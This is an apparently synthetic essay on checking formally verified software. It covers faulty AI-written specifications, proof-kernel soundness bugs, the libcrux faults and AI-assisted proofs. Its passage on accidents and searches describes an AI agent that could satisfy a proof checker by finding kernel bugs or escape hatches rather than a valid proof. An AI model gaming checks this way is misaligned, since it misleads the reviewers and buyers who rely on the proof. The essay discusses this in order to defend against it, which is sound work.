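| The issue, the code and the places to edit | 88.2% |
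| A correct formal specification and a prover | 94.0% to 96.2% (average 95.1%) |
| Correct requirements in structured English | 97.8% |

Passing the tests didn't mean that a patch was right. An AI auditor searched for inputs on which each passing patch went wrong and the developers' fix did not. It overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches, or nearly a third, which lowered the share of issues counted as resolved by 26.8 points to 58.2%. Ma and colleagues describe the drop as about a quarter of the passing patches, but it is about a quarter of all 500 issues. An appendix says this audit was never run, although two tables list it, so the figures need confirmation.

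The correct specifications raised the resolution rate by about ten points. Roughly three came from learning where to edit. Some of the rest probably came from information about the answer, because the agents that wrote the specifications had seen the developers' fix and the hidden tests. The English requirements, which the agents wrote with the same knowledge, helped even more.

Under stricter grading, the result for English fell to 80.0%, while the formal results stayed between 93.6% and 95.0%. Ma and colleagues conclude that only a formal specification closes the gap that the tests leave. But the patches were not all graded the same way. An auditor searched for inputs that broke the patches written from English. For the others, the prover checked a model of the code, and AI judges decided whether the Python patch matched that model. The judges almost always said it did, and nobody searched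 for inputs that broke those Python patches.

The benefit also disappeared on larger tasks. On 242 issues from SWE-bench Pro, whose fixes change about 146 lines on average, Claude resolved 61.2% unaided and 55.8% to 59.9% with a correct specification. Ma and colleagues suggest that the specification drew Claude's attention to only part of the work.

### The text that nobody specified

Claude gained nothing from writing its own specifications, and audits suggest this was because many of them were faulty. In a separate task, Claude had only to write a specification and a small program that satisfied it. On average, 56% of the specifications passed an audit of five properties (46.0% in Nagini, 60.0% in Velvet and 61.4% in Lean). The most common fault, which Ma and colleagues call a lack of faithfulness, was leaving out behaviour the issue required. It appeared in 42.5% of the specifications.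 Demands that contradict the intended behaviour, which they count separately, appeared in 13.1%.

In one example, a huge year in a Django date form crashed the server. Claude's patch stopped the crash by returning the text "1234567821345678-1-1". The developers' fix returned "0-0-0", which the form rejected as an invalid date.

Claude had proved its solution against a specification that required the function to return either a proper date or a fallback. The specification didn't define the fallback text, so both fixes satisfied it. The old code violated the specification by crashing, so the specification passed the check for a known fault.

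The printed excerpt from the bug report doesn't include "0-0-0", so a human reviewer might not have known the exact text. But a reviewer who restated the specification as "if the date is impossible, return a fallback" could have asked what the fallback was and what the form would do with it.

Two other figures seem to contradict the 56%. Among specifications that came with a successful patch, 51% failed the audit, and among those that came with an unsuccessful one, 92% failed. The overall failure rate must therefore be at least 51%, so at most 49% of the specifications can have passed.

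This is because the specifications are different. Claude wrote them while also fixing the issue, and its grade didn't depend on how much they covered. A stronger model audited at least the Nagini ones. The link with unsuccessful patches suggests that a poor specification is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that the specification caused the failure. Claude may have misunderstood the issue and made the same mistake in both the specification and the patch.

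All the auditors were language models. Three voted on each specification, and nearly all used the prover or ran the real code before voting. In the Nagini runs of the specification-only task, they disagreed on 18% of the specifications. The auditors had seen the developers' fix, which nobody has when reviewing new software. Ma and colleagues considered it impractical to check everything by hand, but they report that the examples they inspected were correct. They have revised most of the Nagini specifications since the experiments, so the published ones aren't exactly those Claude received.

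AI judges can also approve a very weak specification. For the Django deletion issue, the specification Claude wrote required only that the identifier be empty afterwards and that the returned count not be negative. A function that cleared the identifier, returned 0 and deleted nothing would satisfy it. Claude's patch was correct, and three judges approved the submission, each with 95% confidence.

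A reviewer who, before reading the specification, lists what the program must do is more likely to notice such an omission. For the deletion issue, that list would start with deleting the object.

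## Checking that the proof is valid

A good theorem is no use if its proof is invalid. Nobody can check a proof as long as the one for xv6 by reading it, but a small program can, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

### How a kernel checks a proof

Suppose an agent has to prove that an array index *i* is less than the array's length *n*. The agent may fail hundreds of times before it finds an argument that works, such as: *i* ≤ *m* and *m* < *n*, so *i* < *n*. The kernel never sees the failed attempts. It receives the finished argument with every step spelled out, and it treats each step the same way:

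- It looks up the rule or lemma that the step uses.
- It confirms that earlier steps proved everything the lemma needs.
- It confirms that the lemma gives exactly the statement that the step claims.

If the agent had shown only that *m* ≤ *n*, the lemma wouldn't apply, because *i* and *n* could be equal. The kernel would reject the proof.

In Lean, a fault in a tactic, a library or an AI agent can make a correct proof fail, but it can't make the kernel accept an invalid one. People who haven't read the proof therefore only need to trust the kernel.

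SPARK, Dafny and Verus normally have no such kernel, so their users have to trust both the program that generates the proof obligations and the solver. SPARK can send an obligation to several solvers, which helps if one has a bug, but not if the obligation was generated incorrectly, because every solver gets the same one.

### Gaps that a successful check can hide

Lean lets an author leave a step unfinished by writing `sorry` in place of a proof, which is useful while the proof is still in progress. Lean prints a warning, but people can easily miss one line in the output of a large build.

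An author can also add an axiom, and if it contradicts the others, every statement becomes provable, including the claim that a faulty program is correct. Features that skip part of the checking carry a similar risk. Lean's `native_decide` runs compiled code instead of having the kernel compute the answer, so the compiler must be trusted too. In Verus, `external_body` makes the checker assume that a function obeys its contract without verifying the function's body. Programmers have good reasons to use these features, such as calling a C library, but someone has to know where they are used.

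| Tool | What to search for | Where to find a list |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | `sorry`, `axiom`, `native_decide` | `#print axioms` |
| Rocq | `Admitted`, `Axiom`, `Parameter`, `bypass_check` | `Print Assumptions` |
| Isabelle | `sorry`, `axiomatization`, `oracle` | `thm_oracles`, which leaves out added axioms |
| Dafny | `assume`, `{:axiom}`, `{:verify false}` | `dafny audit` |
| SPARK | `pragma Assume`, `pragma Annotate`, `SPARK_Mode => Off` | The summary file, `gnatprove.out` |
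| Verus | `assume`, `admit`, `external_body` | A search of the source |

A soundness bug is harder to spot. The kernel itself accepts an invalid step, and the list of axioms may look perfectly normal.

### The checks, in order

1. Rebuild everything from source on a clean, isolated machine. Compiled files from the supplier may not match the source. Building a Lean project also runs code written by the proof's author, so the machine should hold nothing valuable and have no network connection.
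2. List the axioms and escape hatches behind every theorem that matters to the decision. For Lean, the usual three are `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Someone should justify any others in writing.
3. Compare the proved statement with the one a person approved. Use a tool for this, because two statements can look identical while a word in them has different definitions.
4. Export the proof and check it again with an independently written checker.
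5. Record the versions of the source, the libraries, the prover and every checker. Keep the logs, along with a cryptographic hash of the exported proof so that others can confirm they have the same file.
6. When developers fix a soundness bug in the prover or a checker, run the checks again with the new version, even if the code hasn't changed.

A proof may fail after an update even if it never relied on the bug, because new versions also change other things. But until someone finds the cause, the program should count as unproved.

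### Comparator and the independent checkers

Lean's comparator tool does most of steps 2 to 4. A reviewer writes a "challenge" file with the approved statement but no proof, and the author supplies a "solution" file. Comparator compiles the solution in a sandbox and exports the proof. It then confirms that the solution proves the reviewer's statement using only permitted axioms, and runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel. According to the *Comparator* page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, users can add a second check with nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust.

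The export matters because a hostile author's code can interfere with Lean while Lean is compiling it. An exported proof is only data, so it can't run anything.

Comparator's verdict depends on conditions listed in an older copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms. The reviewer must control every file except the solution, and must not have compiled the solution beforehand, since that could have altered the challenge file. The second condition is easy to break because most people's first instinct is to build a new project to see if it works. They should do that on a different machine or in a separate copy.

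A second checker is useful only if it doesn't share the first one's bugs. In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, ran 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. Lean's official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97, but six others accepted the same invalid proof. Judging by their names, those six include two pairs of closely related programs, one of them metalean-slow and metalean-fast. Many of the 36 are experiments (there are versions in COBOL and TeX), so we can't infer that a sixth of serious checkers are unsafe. But a buyer should ask who wrote a second checker and whether they started from someone else's code. Kiota's author, for example, states in the Arena that the checker, which is written in Rust, isn't a modified copy of nanoda.

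### Soundness bugs in 2026

For many years, people found very few soundness bugs in Lean. That changed in 2026. Breitner, one of Lean's developers, attributes the change to AI models that had become very good at finding these bugs (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

In March, researchers using Claude Opus 4.6 found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq. On 22 July, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had more direct ways to cheat. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the bug didn't affect people who used comparator.

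On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add one when it's odd, you always reach 1. Nobody had proved or refuted this. Kumar's proof had no unfinished steps, and both Lean and an older version of nanoda accepted it.

Lean's kernel had skipped a check when handling certain nested data types. Nanoda didn't have that bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar's proof exploited both. Someone had already reported the nanoda bug independently, and a fix had just come out, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected the proof. A team that had recorded only its Lean version couldn't have told whether its second checker, nanoda, included the fix.

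On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the false proof to a small contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later, according to their postmortem, excerpted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They released the corrected version, 4.32.2, the same day.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a response to the Collatz case from outside the Lean community, reasonably questions how much a kernel should do. Isabelle's main logic builds such data types from simpler ones outside the kernel, and the kernel then checks the construction. A mistake in the construction should therefore make a definition fail rather than let a false theorem through. But the post concedes that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and that someone might find a very serious new one at any time.

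In September, the security firm Trail of Bits published a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean marked as correct. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the false proof relied on Lean's compiled code, which gave a different answer for one low-level text function than the function's logical definition did. The kernel was not at fault. The problem affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

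The list of axioms gave this proof away, because it contained a fourth entry for the use of compiled code. Anyone who went only by Lean's blue check marks would have been fooled, but step 2 would have caught it in seconds. (Lean's runtime has had a bug as well, but it affected proved programs as they ran, not whether their proofs were valid.)

### Accidents and searches

Everyone who produced these false proofs was looking for bugs or trying to demonstrate one, and none of the accounts describes someone doing so by accident. A software team could accidentally prove a false theorem about its program only if the proof used one of the unusual features that the kernel handles wrongly and the program was wrong at that same point.

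A wrong specification is much more likely than a kernel that accepts a false statement by accident. Audits by Ma and colleagues found faults in many of the specifications that Claude wrote. Nobody has measured how often kernels make this kind of error, but if it were anywhere near that often, people would have noticed long ago. A careful engineer who wrote the proof and has an afternoon left for checking would do better to spend it on the specification.

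If a program violates its specification, no valid proof of its correctness exists. An AI agent that repeatedly tries to satisfy the checker will then either give up or find an invalid proof that the checker accepts. This can happen without any intention to deceive if the agent's goal amounts to making the check succeed and it has enough attempts.

To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose that one program in ten violates its specification and that every correct program gets a valid proof.

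| Chance that a wrong program's proof passes | Share of accepted proofs that are false |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (by accident) | About 1 in 9 million |
| 1 in 100 (after a determined search) | About 1 in 900 |

The checker could be the same in both rows, but one author searched harder for a way to make it accept an invalid proof. A buyer should therefore ask how the supplier produced the proof, which wouldn't matter if the checker's kernel were perfect.

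Running a second checker reduces the risk. If the checkers are independent, multiplying their failure rates gives the chance that both fail by accident. This calculation doesn't cover an agent that can see both checkers and look for a bug in each, as Kumar's proof demonstrated. A team that doesn't trust the author could keep one checker secret, or at least use a version released after the proof was finished.

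Breitner considers the danger theoretical so far. By December 2026 he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. This is only one developer's experience, though he is well placed to judge. Agents can also use an escape hatch, which is easier than finding a kernel bug. Steps 2 and 3 take so little effort that no team has a reason to skip them.

The search for bugs also helps, because developers fix what it finds. Breitner describes the discoveries of 2026 as a short spike. He thought the real remedy was a checker that came with its own proof that it never accepts a false statement. His first attempt, made with Claude, was a modified nanoda that justified each of its steps in set theory, but it was too slow. He then created con-leche, which has such a proof.

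Con-leche is a Lean program, and its proof presumably relies on Lean's kernel. A bug in that kernel would do harm here only if it had also let through a false proof about con-leche, and people can recheck that proof with other checkers, so this is less circular than it may sound. The proof also assumes that set theory contains no contradiction. Mathematicians have relied on that assumption for about a century, and it's a smaller worry for an engineer than any other risk.

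### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had produced with Claude. The conjecture dates from 1859 and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the proof's length as 17,374,215 lines of Lean. Someone reading 300 lines an hour, four hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 58 years to read it.

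According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge himself said he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it.

The theorem, by contrast, takes up a few lines. In ordinary notation, it is that for every complex number *s*,

if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* ≠ 1 and *s* is not −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(*s*) = 1/2.

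Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function and Re(*s*) is the real part of *s*. People wrote this statement for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, well before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), a journal article, reports on that work. So the proof had to meet a standard that neither Alpöge nor Claude had set. De Millo and colleagues asked for this kind of independence, which few software specifications have.

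The statement could still be wrong if Mathlib had defined ζ incorrectly, so Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also tested whether the theorem implies other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, as Head Topics reports. Software teams can do something similar by deriving consequences from a specification and checking whether any look odd.

Sutherland (2026) published the results of each check, with logs and hashes, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The table combines his results from the evening of 20 November with the status two days later, as reported in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* and *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

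| Check | Result by 22 November |
|---|---|
| Build from source | All 175,187 modules compiled without errors |
| Rebuild on an isolated machine | Produced the same 61.6 GB export, byte for byte |
| Axioms | Only the three standard ones |
| Comparison of statements | All five main theorems matched |
| Lean's official kernel, one module at a time | Accepted every module |
| Lean's official kernel, on the full export | Still running |
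| Comparator, from start to finish | Still running |
| nanoda, on the full export | Accepted it in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche, on the full export | Accepted it in just over 3 minutes |
| lean4lean, another checker written in Lean | Accepted every module |

Five modules hit lean4lean's limit on the number of steps and passed once Sutherland raised it. Older copies of con-leche and its sister program con-ron declined the proof because they didn't support one kind of data type in it. Neither hitting the limit nor declining is a rejection, but a declined proof hasn't been accepted either, so a record that allows only "pass" and "fail" would misreport both outcomes.

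The proof used Lean 4.33.1, which had the problem that Trail of Bits found. The proof's list of axioms shows that it didn't rely on compiled code, so the problem isn't alarming here. This version of Lean is also later than the one that fixed the Collatz bug.

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. It lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had checked the exported proof, although Sutherland's own run on the full export hadn't finished. Somebody else may have completed one. This matters little to the conclusion, because the official kernel had accepted every module separately and other checkers had accepted the whole export, but a safety assessor would want to see the log of a completed run.

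Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so the same company's AI helped with both the proof and its checking. His files let other people repeat the checks without Claude Code. Dozens of people had built the proof within a day, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

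The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The listing is not evidence against the proof, because the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct", but said that no human understands it yet.

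Mathematicians want to learn from a proof why a theorem is true. Kevin Buzzard compiled and checked Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem himself in September, and according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he said we learn nothing about mathematics from it. A hospital that buys an infusion pump doesn't need to know why the theorem is true. It needs the theorem to be true and someone to understand the pump.

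But a pump's proof won't attract dozens of volunteers, so the manufacturer will have to assign the checks to someone who didn't produce the proof, and rerun them after every relevant fix. The computing should be affordable. Checking all 17 million lines with comparator takes about 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space, according to Sutherland's instructions, and a proof about a pump is likely to be far smaller.

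## Checking that the proved code is the code that runs

Even a valid proof of the right theorem is usually about source code, and each step between that code and the software running on a patient's infusion pump adds an assumption.

### From the source to the patient

Suppose a team has proved that the function calculating the pump's motor speed is correct. The proof applies to the pump at the bedside only if the team is also right about everything below.

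| Layer | What the team assumes | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper (hand-written code that calls the function) | It passes valid inputs and acts on the result | It passes millilitres per minute instead of per hour |
| Libraries | They keep to their contracts | One of them rounds differently |
| Translation tools | The prover's version of the code means the same as the source | The two versions treat overflow differently |
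| Compiler | The machine code does what the source does | An optimization changes a result |
| Runtime (support code that comes with the language) | It allocates memory correctly | It allocates too small a block |
| Operating system | The program gets its memory and enough processor time | Another task delays it |
| Hardware | The chip follows its manual | Heat flips a bit |
| Physical setting | Sensors, tubes and people behave as the specification supposes | A nurse enters a weight in pounds |

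When one proved function calls another, the checker requires a proof that the caller meets the precondition. It requires no such proof for an unproved wrapper, so the wrapper deserves particular attention. If the wrapper passes an invalid input, the theorem no longer guarantees anything. The wrapper can test the precondition at run time and reject invalid inputs, which often takes only a line or two of code.

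The seL4 team has been unusually open about its assumptions. The 2009 proof by Klein and colleagues took these things for granted:

- The C compiler is correct.
- About 600 lines of assembly code are correct.
- The 1,200 lines of C that start the machine are correct.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- The hardware works as documented.

The team later proved that the compiled kernel matches the C code for some processors, so the proofs no longer have to assume that the compiler is correct there. They still assume that devices able to write directly to memory are switched off, restricted or trusted, and they don't rule out leaks through timing. The assumption that the hardware works correctly can also fail. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a hardware flaw that no proof about source code could have ruled out. It let programs on many Intel processors read memory that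 the processor was supposed to protect.

### Drawing the boundary

A team can draw the verification boundary for its own product in four steps.

1. List every file and library that the build puts into the product. Work from the build itself, because a design document may leave out a library that someone added later.
2. For each function, find out from the checker's log what it proved in this build: functional correctness, the absence of run-time errors, or nothing. A proof that the build skipped counts as nothing.
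3. Mark every call between proved and unproved code, and write down what each side relies on.
4. Count the lines on each side.

The original seL4 proof covered 7,500 lines of the kernel, about 81%, and left out the other 1,800. These figures exclude the compiler, which is far larger than the kernel.

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that HACL\*, a verified cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux, contains 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified code, plus 1,800 lines of C support code without proofs. Only 1.3% of the library therefore lacks proofs. Yet over nine years of use, reported bugs were more often in that 1.3%, for example in code that handles byte order on different processors. The developers also twice found mistakes in the specifications.

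So the share of lines verified is a poor guide to the share of faults, and it may not show which routines have no proof. In the libcrux library's code for ML-DSA, a digital signature scheme, the build listed 27 modules for verification. These handled tasks such as arithmetic and encoding, but the list did not include the top-level code for signing and for checking signatures.

### Random programs, reviewers and fuzzers

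Compilers offer the fairest comparison between proved and unproved code. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe Csmith, a tool they built to write random C programs. If the same program gives different answers when built with two compilers, at least one of the compilers is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

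CompCert, one of those compilers, has a machine-checked proof covering most of its work. A passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) says it is striking that the middle part of CompCert had none of the bugs the team had found in that part of every other compiler. The team did find faults elsewhere in CompCert, including some in its front end, which had no proof at the time. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which they couldn't find a wrong-code bug. This is good evidence that the proofs worked, because the same random programs went through both the middle part and the front end.

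In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used code review and testing to examine IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems for computers that work together over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients incorrect results. The researchers traced the bugs to violated assumptions that the verified components relied on.

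MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, lists three weak points: the interface between verified and unverified code, the specifications, and the use of the verification tools. A specification might leave open whether a server may carry out a request twice. A client that gets no reply may resend its request, so if the request is a payment, the customer could pay twice even though the theorem still holds.

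The test of lean-zip in April 2026 found the same pattern in an AI-written program. For *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer told Claude to look for faults in the code, after removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know it was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 hostile files by hand. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory fault in the proved application code.

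It did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. To store an array of *n* bytes, the runtime allocated *n* + 24 bytes of memory, but it calculated that sum with 64-bit numbers. If *n* was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped round to 23. The runtime then read the data into a block of about 23 bytes and overwrote whatever came after it. A 156-byte ZIP file that falsely listed its data as that large could trigger the fault. Lean's developers fixed it in version 4.28.1, according to the release notes (Lean, 2026).

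Claude also found that a ZIP file with a declared size of several exabytes made lean-zip run out of memory and crash. No theorems had been proved about the code that reads ZIP archives, and that code used the declared size without checking it. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the declared size with the size of the file. The same check in lean-zip would have stopped both attacks, so a reviewer who read the archive code and asked what would happen if the declared size was false could have prevented them.

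The absence of memory faults is less impressive than the number of runs suggests, because Lean's language rules prevent most such faults even in programs without proofs. Claude credited Lean's type system in its own assessment. The fuzzers also mainly checked for crashes and memory errors, not wrong output. The CompCert result is better evidence for proofs.

### The faults in libcrux

The messaging app Signal uses code from the Rust library libcrux for ML-KEM, a method of agreeing on a secret key that should resist quantum computers. In February 2026 Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software began publishing faults in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) eventually counted thirteen vulnerabilities, placing nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs that were supposed to be inside the verification boundary.

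Some accounts call the developers Cryspen and others call them CE Labs. Cryspen is the correct name for the company in this dispute. It dates from December 2021, according to Cryspen's *About us*, and it published the libraries and replied to Kobeissi. Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) is dated 25 June, more than four months after the reply. CE Labs is a spin-off that took over the cryptographic engineering. Kobeissi revised his paper that same day, and it now uses the new name even for earlier events, as do some copies of his blog posts. (Cryspen has since renamed itself pereq.)

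In November 2025, before Kobeissi got involved, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys from the same seed on two computers. Some processors lack an instruction that the library uses, and the unproved substitute for it passed on the wrong arguments. A byte-order mistake, also in unproved code, caused decryption failures in Signal's system for renewing keys.

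Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) describes five more faults in unproved code, including these:

- The hpke-rs library numbered its messages with a 32-bit counter. After 4,294,967,296 messages the counter silently returned to zero, so the library reused numbers that must never repeat under the same key. An attacker could then recover messages or forge them. At 1,000 messages a second, this would take about 50 days. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) rates the fault critical, at 9.3.
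- The same library didn't reject a shared secret consisting entirely of zeros, although the standard requires it to. An attacker could force this secret on a user and then predict the keys.
- A verified decryption function correctly returned an error when a message was damaged, but the unverified wrapper around it crashed the program. Somebody had already written the correct error handling on the next line and commented it out.

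Two others were in the code that checks ML-DSA signatures. A signature contains a list of numbers, and the checker must reject the signature if any number is too large. For the smallest version of the scheme, Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) gives the correct limit as 130,994. The code doubled one term in the formula, so it used 262,066. The format can't represent a number above 131,072, so the check could never reject anything. The signing code in the same library had the right formula. Cryspen fixed the limit on 4 March.

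### The faults inside the boundary

Kobeissi's other four findings are odder, because he found mistakes in the mathematics and not in the program.

To decompress a number in ML-KEM, a program multiplies, divides and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programs usually round by adding half the divisor before dividing. The specification always added 1,664, half of a different divisor, so at the coarsest compression level it decompressed 0 to 832 instead of 0.

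Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* claims that the specification was wrong for every input at all five levels of compression. This is true of four levels but exaggerated for the finest, where the divisor is 2,048. There, the wrong formula still gives the right answer for 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including 0.

Elsewhere, the specification of encryption added two quantities in different mathematical representations without first converting one, like adding miles to kilometres. A lemma about reading 12-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 4,095, stated that they would all fit in a single bit. The specification of a multiplication instruction, used in proofs about ML-DSA, computed *x* × *x* instead of *x* × *y*.

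None of these made the running program compute a wrong answer. The Rust code rounded correctly, converted the quantities before adding them, and used the processor's real multiplication. "Vulnerability" is therefore a strong word for them, but they are still serious because people trusted the code on the basis of those specifications and proofs.

### The reply and the answer to it

Bhargavan, one of Cryspen's founders, replied on 12 February that verified libraries can have bugs and need as much review and testing as any others. Over the past decade, his teams had repeatedly seen bugs in wrappers and platform-specific code, but not in large verified components. He admitted introducing the faulty substitute instruction, in code that never ran on the newer Arm machines he tested. Cryspen had started to make its documentation more precise. But he also wrote that "no bugs have been found in the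 verified code".

Kobeissi responded by pointing to the faults in ML-KEM. According to him, Cryspen's status page listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified, while a comment at the top of the file marked it as "lax". The build skipped proofs in slow modules by default, and he found no script or setting in the repository that turned them on. The build also skipped the proof meant to connect the encryption code to its specification.

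Kobeissi also complained that Cryspen had blocked his account and closed his proposed fixes, then merged them a few days later under its chief executive's name. He said the reply mentioned only two of the six vulnerabilities known by then and left out the repeating counter. Cryspen's advisories do credit him, both for faults in libcrux and for the counter in hpke-rs. Flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post firmly on Kobeissi's side, quotes Bhargavan as later telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

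Both men have a commercial interest. Symbolic Software sells audits, and in May it released a competitor to hpke-rs. But anyone who can read a few lines of code can confirm most of Kobeissi's findings, so his motives matter little here.

Bhargavan's claim holds only if "verified code" means running code whose proofs somebody had checked. Nobody in this dispute showed a fault in such code. Kobeissi is right that a user who read the status page would have taken the phrase to cover much more, and the user's reading is what matters when someone decides which code to leave unread.

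Running the skipped proofs would probably have exposed all three ML-KEM faults. The code was right and the specification wrong, so any attempt to prove that they matched should have failed, and somebody would have looked into it. Kobeissi therefore goes too far when he writes that even complete proofs would only have shown the ML-KEM code to be correct by the wrong definition. Running the proofs wouldn't have exposed the faulty multiplication, because the statements that relied on it were axioms. To find that fault, someone had to read the definition of the multiplication or try it on numbers such as 3 and 5.

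He also writes that the first five faults he reported are not the kind that formal verification is designed to catch. This is true of the missing check for zeros, unless the specification had required it. But a proof of the absence of run-time errors should have found both the counter that wrapped round and the wrapper that crashed, if Cryspen had extended the proof to that code.

The running ML-KEM code has done well in tests since then. Symbolic Software ran its own tests on a later version of libcrux, which passed 54, failed none and skipped 24. *cross checking post quantum kem part 2* reports about ten million runs comparing libcrux with other implementations, which found no differences.

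### When the prover sees a different program

Cryspen's proofs depend on hax, a tool that translates Rust into F\*, the language the prover uses. The translation takes 35 steps, and no one has proved any of them correct. If the translation changes what a program means, the theorem may not hold for the Rust code that runs.

Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* presents five small programs that Kobeissi wrote to expose such gaps. F\* accepted three of them in full.

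In one case, the code sets a bit that it should clear, and the next line tells the prover to assume that the bit is clear. The contradiction lets F\* accept anything that follows, but a search for commands that bypass proof would find the line.

Another function does arithmetic that can overflow. If it does, the prover's version stops, but a Rust release build continues with a wrong number. This causes harm only if a caller violates the function's precondition, which is another reason to read the wrappers.

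The third is a correct version of the cipher ChaCha20, which repeatedly rotates numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 bits. The F\* library declares the rotation function's type but doesn't specify what the function does, so F\* would also have accepted rotations of 15, 11, 7 and 6. The cipher's standard test values would catch that mistake immediately.

F\* didn't fully verify the other two programs, which used a kind of loop that hax handles badly. Kobeissi attributes this to a separate limitation of the prover and points out that projects often skip the proofs of such modules.

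He built these examples to make a point and did not find them in libcrux. He accepts that hax provides real verification for simple loops with fixed bounds and precise specifications. Still, a reviewer of translated code should ask to see the version the prover received, and the team should test the build it will ship.

### Which check would have found each fault

The table sorts fifteen faults, thirteen from Kobeissi's paper and two from lean-zip, by the check most likely to have found each one before release.

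| Check | Faults it would have found | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the proved code | None | 0 |
| Reading the wrappers and other unproved code | The repeating counter, the missing check for zeros, the crashing wrapper, two faults in checking ML-DSA signatures, two other departures from good practice in signature code, and lean-zip's archive reader | 8 |
| Reading the specification and lemmas | The rounding constant, the missing conversion, the 12-bit lemma and the faulty multiplication | 4 |
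| Testing | The substitute instruction, the byte order and the overflow in Lean's runtime | 3 |

Some of these could go in another row. For example, a single damaged message would have exposed the crashing wrapper, and running the skipped proofs would have helped with three of the four specification faults. The zero is also partly due to where people looked. Kobeissi searched near verification boundaries because he was studying them. But Claude didn't know which parts of lean-zip had proofs, and Csmith's random programs exercised all of CompCert. The 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found fit the same pattern, since all of them came from violated assumptions.

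The figure of zero applies only to the properties each proof covers. For example, the swapped fields in the SSH component were in code proved only to be free of run-time errors. Reviewers looking for wrong results should treat such code as unproved.

Reviewers should start by checking the wrappers and the specification against the relevant standard. Several of the libcrux faults were plain departures from a published standard, and a line-by-line comparison had a good chance of catching them. Testers should run the release build on every type of processor the product supports, including the old ones, and feed it damaged and hostile input.

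At 300 lines an hour, one person could read the 1,800 unproved lines of HACL\* in six hours. Reading the 135,000 lines generated from verified code would take 450 hours, and the record so far suggests that most of that time would be wasted.

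## When an AI wrote the code, the specification and the proof

A proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a valid proof is no weaker for being written by an AI. AI authorship matters for what the proof assumes, above all that the specification is right. If people write the specification, an AI's program has to meet a standard that the AI didn't choose, but an AI that writes both can put the same misunderstanding into both, and perhaps no person has thought through what the program should do.

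Philipp's *The Prover Is the Judge*, published in July 2026, gives a detailed account of software made this way. Philipp works for secunet, a German security company. The faulty SSH component comes from his collection.

### What the agents at secunet proved

The agents ran first on GPT-5.5 and later on Claude Opus 4.8, and the change made no noticeable difference to quality. They started from published standards or plain descriptions. For each component, an agent wrote tests, contracts and code, then ran SPARK's prover and used the error messages to fix problems. A human supervisor set the general direction and reviewed results, but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps.

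| Component | What the prover established | Main checks besides proof |
|---|---|---|
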